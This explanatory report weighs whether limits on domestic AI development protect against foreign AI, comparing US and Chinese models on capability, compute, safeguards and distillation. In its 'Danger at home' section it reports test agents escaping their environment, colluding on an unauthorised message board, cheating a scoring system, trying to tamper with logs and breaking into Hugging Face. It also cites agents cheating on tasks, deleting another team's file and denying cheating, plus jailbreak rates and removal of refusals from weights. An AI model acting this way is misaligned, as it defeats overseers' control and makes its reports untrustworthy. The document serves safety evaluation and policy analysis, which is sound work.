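# Dangerous AI from foreign developers, and whether limits on domestic AI development protect against it

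## What is the argument about domestic limits and foreign AI?

Governments face calls to slow, restrict or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence inside their borders. A common objection is that developers in other countries will carry on, leaving a country that held back without an adequate defence against what they build. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, but any government faces the same problem, because its rules bind domestic developers (those within its legal reach) but not foreign ones.

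Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of the Canadian Parliament, raised the objection on 1 December 2025 at a hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025). The witnesses, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, which they run, had asked Canada to forbid the development of superintelligence on its soil. Barrett asked what would happen if Canada restricted development while Russia or China stayed out of the treaty. He said Canadians might then "just watch and hope that things don't get out of hand", without the tools to defend themselves. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* records his last question, which was whether "we can also use models to defend us against rogue states".

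Alfour answered that there is a real race until somebody builds superintelligence, and that after that everyone loses, whoever built it. Alfour was talking about racing and did not say whether one country's models can protect it from another's. The answer also depends on the definition of superintelligence Leahy had given the committee, which was AI more competent than all humans at every relevant cognitive task and capable of acting beyond human oversight and control. If superintelligence can by definition act beyond human control, it follows almost automatically that no country could steer it to its own advantage. Someone who thinks a developer could keep extremely capable AI under control will not accept that everyone loses, and will ask Barrett's question again.

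### Models, weights and dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so fixed definitions go out of date. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised a 2023 debate about pausing AI in which the suggested threshold was more training computation than OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed. But training keeps getting cheaper. According to figures from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, cited in Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, and an equivalent now costs about $73.

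Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. A developer can keep that file on its own computers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that American regulators have no direct control over such a release. Developers use safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) to try to stop a model from helping with serious harm. A company that runs the model itself can watch for abuse and cut off a user, but it can do neither once the weights are published.

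The argument concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a global scale. The main routes to such harm are misuse, in which a person or group uses a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon; loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it; and use by a hostile state. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises all three. Domestic models carry these risks too. A terrorist can use a domestic model, and a system that has escaped its operators is just as dangerous if it was trained domestically.

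### Kinds of limit

"Limits on AI" covers policies that have little in common:

- A halt stops the training of more capable models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds.
- Pacing slows the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping development.
- Limits on release let a developer train a model but delay, stage or forbid access to it.
- Duties to test and report make a developer look for dangerous capabilities and disclose what it finds.

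The best-known call for a halt is the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. Alexander found nobody in that year's debate willing to defend it as written, partly because most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. In July 2026, thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, in which AI builds AI. They wanted a slowdown that countries could verify, and Notebookcheck stresses that they did not ask anyone to switch anything off.

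The United States has already limited the release of some AI models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The foreign AI objection is much stronger against some of these policies than others. A halt reduces a country's advantage every month it lasts, while requiring developers to publish test results may barely reduce it. Opponents of regulation often fail to separate the two kinds of policy. David Sacks, the investor who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still co-chairs a presidential advisory council, complained about bans on new data centers and federal pre-approval of models together.

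### The case against limits

Set out as premises, the objection is this:

1. Foreign developers will reach dangerous capabilities whether or not domestic developers hold back.
2. Advanced AI built at home can defend against what they build.
3. Limits at home weaken that defence by more than they reduce the danger from domestic AI.
4. So limits at home raise global risk.

Sacks supported the claim about foreign developers by citing Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had beaten leading American ones on several tests, and wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". But a developer that is close behind would not necessarily reach the same level on its own. The lead is the number of months by which the best domestic models are ahead of the best foreign ones. Catch-up time is the number of months a foreign developer would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The two are equal only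 if the follower would keep up its pace after the leader stopped. Some of a follower's progress comes from the leader's work, through publication, copying, hiring or theft. This part is called diffusion. The more diffusion there is, the longer catch-up time becomes relative to the lead. Testing the premise therefore requires measurements of the lead and an estimate of how much foreign progress comes from diffusion.

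The difference has practical weight. Alexander gives the simple arithmetic: if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, the West can pause for 1.9999 years and still be first. In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, as reported by Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. On the same arithmetic that leaves room for a halt of about half a year, and for a longer one if catch-up time exceeds the lead. (This assumes that somebody can tell when the verge has arrived, which Alexander doubts.)

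The claim about defence concerns defensive AI, meaning AI that finds and repairs weaknesses, detects attacks or develops countermeasures. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece from the summer of 2026, argues that every government should assume it is permanently under cyberattack, so a pause would let other countries overtake American companies just when Americans need to stay ahead in identifying and fixing vulnerabilities. Software is a favourable example because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. It is much less obvious that a better domestic model protects anyone from an engineered virus. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee of a fear of new cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses" (testimony summarised in Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

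Whether a lead in AI protects a country depends on the offence-defence balance for each threat, meaning how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it, and on whether owning the stronger model changes that ratio. Society can prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. A lead helps defence only if defenders get access to the new models during that time and act on what they find.

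Whether a limit weakens defence more than it reduces danger depends on the limit. A rule on release can keep a model from the general public while leaving it with the people who patch software, but a halt on training denies the next model to both groups. It also matters whether regulation makes a country lose its lead. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, grants that China is closing the gap but denies that too much American regulation is the reason. If he is right, lifting the rules would not restore the lead. On the other side, Nora Belrose predicted in the 2023 debate that a pause would make foreign AI worse, because the researchers least concerned with safety would go to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, and governments there would invest heavily to leap ahead. These forecasts could be checked against movements of staff and money after a real restriction.

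The conclusion about global risk also assumes that restraint at home changes nothing abroad. Barrett built this assumption into the question, but most versions leave it out. If a rival slows down in response, the total risk is different. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that even a signed treaty would not help, because American law would enforce it at home while Beijing cheated (NIPP, 2026). That makes unilateral restraint, in which one country limits its own AI development without a matching limit elsewhere, the hard case. Researchers can use formal models of races to find when such restraint raises total risk, and the record of countries that gave up a technology alone to see how rivals behaved.

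### The case for limits

The opposing argument takes the same form:

1. The most capable domestic models are themselves a source of catastrophic risk.
2. Advances at home spread abroad, so faster domestic progress brings dangerous foreign models sooner.
3. Racing erodes caution, at home and among rivals.
4. So limits at home can lower global risk, even if no other country adopts them.

As evidence that domestic AI is dangerous, Leahy and Alfour point to American companies that offer models capable of hacking to everyone, including adversaries, with what they call superficial guardrails. They add that attackers have already used AI hosted by American companies against American targets. Safety tests and incident records can help assess this danger, especially when testers give domestic and foreign models the same tests. A domestic model adds less to the total danger if it refuses dangerous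 requests far more reliably than a foreign one.

The two arguments conflict over how much foreign progress depends on advances spreading from the United States. Leahy and Alfour say that American companies publish key techniques, lose trained staff to Chinese firms, secure their systems poorly, and sell access that allows distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Matheny worried in 2023 that the most likely dangerous models were ones stolen from the United States or built with American technology. Even Amodei, whose company is among the leaders, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If most foreign progress comes from this spread, a domestic halt would slow foreign developers too, and they would not necessarily reach dangerous capabilities anyway, or at least not nearly as soon. If little of it does, the objection's first premise, that foreign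 developers will reach those capabilities anyway, still stands.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts accepts that many groups are building AI as fast as they can, but denies that this shows speed is in their interest. She compares them to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, when nobody yet knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The analogy works for loss of control, but less well for an AI that stays obedient to a hostile state, because that state may really benefit from it.

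American officials adopted the opposite view after the release of ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They came to believe that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If being first does not bring lasting dominance, a lead of a few months is worth much less. To judge whether competition reduces caution, one can check whether developers shorten their tests or weaken their safety commitments when a competitor gets close.

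The two conclusions can both be true. The case for limits concludes only that domestic limits can protect against dangerous foreign AI, and the objection might not apply to some limits. For example, a government could restrict most of the leaks Leahy and Alfour list without closing any data centers.

### Who holds which position in late 2026

David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, came away convinced that the vast majority of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. That still seems a fair description of today's public debate.

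Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejects any moratorium on AI because "we will lose our edge to China", and thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks is happy for the two companies to slow down if they wish, but wants them held accountable through product liability rather than an approval regime. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fear that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic."

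At the other end, Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back a bill to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States.

ControlAI, the campaign group for which Leahy and Alfour wrote their essay, takes a middle position. It thinks each country should ban superintelligence at home whatever others do, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. But it opposes a one-country ban on data centers as "unilateral disarmament", because computing power has military and economic uses. It wants limits on data centers and similar resources to take effect only once enough countries have joined. Grace argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view, so "they are racing" is a poor excuse for giving up on coordination.

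Amodei accepts much of the objection and still wants to slow down. He wrote in November 2026 that AI pointed in the right direction is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In the same essay, he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he argues for a slower pace under a plan that includes coordination with China. He has called the possibility that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow down the "toughest dilemma" of the proposal. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark sorts people who worry about AI into those who would race to superintelligence safely, because someone will build it anyway, and those who would not race at all. Amodei does not fit comfortably into either group.

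A Chinese state newspaper reported that remark in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The experts Qi interviewed saw little difference between Amodei and Johnson, since in their view both want to contain China and keep the American lead. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, expected no company to slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

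## How do foreign models compare with domestic ones in capability and safety?

The case against limits assumes that the danger comes from foreign AI and that domestic AI can defend against it. That would be mistaken if foreign models were too weak to do much harm, or if domestic ones were just as dangerous. Governments and private testers have measured both capability and safety, mostly by comparing American models with Chinese open-weight ones, because anyone with enough hardware can download and test open-weight models.

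### How far behind?

To calculate a lag in months, an evaluator gives many models the same tests, turns each model's results into a single score, and plots the scores against release dates. The evaluator then finds when a leading developer first released a model that scored as high as the foreign one. The time between the two releases is the lag.

The Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, finished testing it three weeks later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cybersecurity tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

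The single score comes from item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so a model can get a score even if the evaluator ran only some of the tests on it. On CAISI's scale, every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points ahead solves it about 76% of the time, and a model 400 points ahead about 91%.

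The lag in months is then roughly the gap in points divided by the points the leaders gain each month. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. That implies the leaders were gaining about two points a month. If they doubled their pace, the same eight points would be a lag of only two months, so a shorter lag can mean that the leaders have sped up rather than that the followers are closer in ability.

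Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports similar work. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier CAISI test of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most recent figure is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) by Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher who used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

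| Source | Date of estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | most of 2025 | best open-weight models, cyber | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | best open-weight models, general | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | best open-weight models, general | 4 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
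| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | best open-weight models, cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 3 |

The estimates differ partly because they test different skills, but this doesn't explain all of the difference. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months and CAISI estimated eight, both for general ability. Whether the test questions are public also matters a lot. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* put open models roughly eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

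CAISI found that GLM-5.2 kept up with American models on a public test but not on a private one. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4%, slightly above the 90.9% of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect, because a test on which every model scores above 90% can't separate them. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained on.

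The measured gap also depends on the date. A trailing developer looks closest to the leaders on the day it releases a model, then falls further behind until its next release. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months for DeepSeek's spring model to six for GLM-5.2, which came from a different company.

It is hard to find a steady trend in these estimates. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* puts DeepSeek V3 almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Since then, AISI's figure for the cybersecurity gap has shrunk, while Epoch AI's figure for the general gap has grown from three months to four. Sacks's June 2026 figure of "six to nine months" fits CAISI's results but looks too long compared with Epoch AI's and Raschka's general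 figures.

### What a few months amount to

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, shows what such a gap means in practice. One part of the test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Another part used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, for 20 of these flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

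Still, Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody has given it a way in. They also noted that the simulation was easier than reality because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers had built in.

Both foreign and domestic models have since improved. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network designed like a properly secured company, with no planted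 way in.

These comparisons all date models from their release, so they leave out models that companies have not released. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap between the best American and the best Chinese system is probably wider than the table suggests. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but a company that publishes its weights soon after finishing a model has less in reserve. Nobody outside the companies can say how many months this adds to the gap.

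The other omission makes the gap look too wide, at least for misuse. The testers had the developers' filters switched off to measure the most that American models could do. A criminal who rents one of those models gets it with the filters on, and has to register with OpenAI or Anthropic to use the versions that are best at finding exploits, but can use the full capability of Kimi K3. The gap that matters to a hospital's security staff is between what attackers can use from each country, which must be smaller than the gap in raw ability and may sometimes favour the Chinese model.

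The lag also limits the adaptation buffer. If an American model is the first to have a dangerous skill, society has about as long to prepare as an open-weight model takes to match it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time.

### Computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in test scores. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that this was about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

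Analysts convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this measure but cautions that counting operations is not enough on its own. Memory is a particular problem for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for roughly 200 times the output overall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave a gap of about a hundredfold.

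Chinese developers do not depend on Huawei alone, so none of this measures how much computing power they can use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Some have rented Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that American chip controls now restrict.

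Companies with much less hardware still stay within a few months of the leaders. Efficient engineering must explain some of this, and distillation may explain more. Hardware also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. If a country's model is three months behind and it can run only a tenth as many copies, the country is further behind than test scores suggest, at least for work such as searching for software flaws, which thousands of copies can do at the same time.

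### Safeguards

A weaker model can still be more dangerous than a stronger one if nothing stops it from helping with an attack. In a 2025 CAISI evaluation that used a widely known technique for bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The developers of those models have since replaced them several times, and the 2026 results are more mixed. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the best of 30 public techniques for getting round refusals. But when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved writing exploits, without stating any bad purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI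 did not check whether the answers were accurate, so this result measures the model's willingness to answer and is only weak evidence of how much it would help an attacker. Kimi K3 attempted all of the offensive work in the joint British and American test, despite its safeguards.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, a harsher finding than CAISI's. The two findings are probably consistent, because the model CAISI tested refused openly criminal questions but complied when the task looked like ordinary security work. The second kind of request is hard for any developer to handle, since a company testing its own defences asks for the same thing as an attacker.

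CAISI has a stake in the comparison. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its listed duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". It also tested the two countries' models differently. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai and DeepSeek use on their paid services, but tested the safeguards of American models with the companies' filters in place. Z.ai's own service might well do better. But the unfiltered model is the right one to test for misuse, because anyone can download it.

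This is also why even a good score would offer limited reassurance. The download does not include the developer's filters and monitoring. It does include the model's trained tendency to refuse, but that is stored in the weights, and anyone who has the file can change them until the refusals stop, without the developer knowing. CAISI did not test any model altered in this way, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

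The weakness comes from publishing weights, which American companies also do. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which thousands of people try to get models to misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that the easiest to break of the 24 models in the company's November 2026 contest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, one of Nvidia's open models, against which 11.4% of attempts succeeded. The hardest was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%. Closed American models also differ from one another. In Gray Swan's tests of requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and those of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time.

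### What Chinese developers have to do, and what they promise

China regulated generative AI earlier than the United States, but mainly to address dangers other than weapons and hacking. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make a company responsible for what its system tells the Chinese public. Services that could sway public opinion must go through a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under an accompanying technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The risks listed in the standard include subversion, discrimination and leaking trade secrets. A company that passes has shown that it can train a model to refuse, so inability is a less convincing explanation for weak refusals on weapons and hacking.

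The Measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They don't cover someone in Canada who downloads a Chinese model and runs it at home. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, but companies face no penalty for ignoring this guidance.

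Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework with warning thresholds and "red lines" for dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and self-replication.

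GLM-5.3 tested whether such promises affect behaviour. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

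Then it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks may be long enough for vetted partners to repair some software, but the screening and monitoring don't protect anyone from copies run elsewhere.

### Danger at home

The best-documented case of AI systems escaping their operators' control in 2026 happened at OpenAI, an American company. In July, agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

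*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test of hacking skill for which OpenAI had placed about 1,200 agents in separate environments. The agents found a way to communicate and set up an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and over the following days they worked together to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents joined the attack. The apparent aim was to learn how the scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026) also reports that at least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

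No user had asked for any of this, and it did not depend on weak refusals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays METR's account that Anthropic had reported similar escapes. METR also said it had documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly went against their developers' or users' intentions.

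The public knows this much because OpenAI let outsiders in, though one reader of the report complained that the terms were too restrictive. The list of known incidents doesn't show that American AI gets out of control more often than Chinese AI. American developers run more agents on more capable models, so there are more opportunities for something to go wrong, but more people are also checking them for problems.

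METR has also examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

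If domestic models are safe mainly because of what they cannot yet do, then each gain in capability reduces that safety, and a government cannot assume that the next model will be as safe as the last. The objection to limits holds only if safeguards improve at least as fast as capabilities, and METR did not find that they had.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that compares how often different developers' agents cheat. The test uses 25 scenarios of ordinary work in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the task and crossing a boundary to finish it. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then ended the job without filing a report.

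GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two closed American models did even worse, with SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

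The best and worst models in the test were all American, and Google's own models differ from one another by more than 50 percentage points. A customer who wanted an honest agent would learn more from the developer and version than from the country. AISI had found in July that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated too.

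Cheating on office tasks is a debatable measure of catastrophic risk. Anthropic researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, so the rates are probably somewhat informative. But a low rate guarantees little when a company runs thousands of agents. At 0.8%, a group of 1,200 agents would still produce about ten cheats, and the Hugging Face agents shared their cheats. The company with the best score in this test also had the break-in four months earlier, though with older models.

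The evidence so far suggests that American and Chinese models pose different main dangers. The most capable models, many of them unreleased, currently run inside American companies, so an agent that escapes control is most likely to do great damage there. For misuse, Chinese open-weight models are the greater worry, because they give everyone capabilities that were recently at the frontier, and anyone can remove their refusals. A limit on domestic development cannot recall the Chinese models already released, but it can delay their successors if Chinese developers depend on leading American models for part of their progress.

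Safety tests are almost no help in judging the danger from a hostile state, because a government that wants a model for attacks will train or alter it to comply, however often the public version refuses. The relevant measures for that danger are how far foreign models lag behind American ones and how many chips each country has, and both currently favour the United States.

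## How much does foreign AI progress depend on the domestic frontier?

If American AI development stopped, Chinese developers' catch-up time would depend on how much of their progress is their own. Suppose they are six months behind and half their speed comes from American work. If that help ended on the day American development did, they would need twelve months to close the gap. If it had supplied 80% of their speed, they would need thirty. (The sum is the lead divided by the share of progress a follower makes without help.)

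A halt in American development would not end this help immediately. A foreign company six months behind would still have six months of American work to learn from, and it could keep querying American models already on sale. A halt might therefore do little to stop such a company from catching up, but much more to slow it afterwards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that copying the leaders' methods and training on their outputs mainly help companies with far less computing power catch up. To have a chance of overtaking the leaders, it argues, these companies need better methods of their own.

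### Published methods and proof that something works

Much of what a follower needs has been published. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone can build on it. Even when a company keeps a method secret, other developers learn from its announcement that the problem can be solved and is worth funding, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less computing power. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design.

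Security rules can't stop foreign developers from imitating the leader's breakthroughs unless the leader hides the results themselves. A halt to domestic development would leave them no new results to imitate.

Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. A follower still has to find out what works and then spend months on a training run, while the leader keeps advancing. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy the leader's methods.

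### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation gets most of the attention. In its simplest form, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, describes other uses of the stronger model, such as removing errors from training data or grading a model's work during training. The step-by-step reasoning behind an answer is the most valuable thing to copy. American companies often hide it, so distillers look for prompts that reveal it.

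According to the most detailed company account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026), three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during this activity, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the newest model was more useful to MiniMax than the previous one, and so that a slower American frontier would have set MiniMax back somewhat.

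On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' central claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also named specific models, saying for example that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning.

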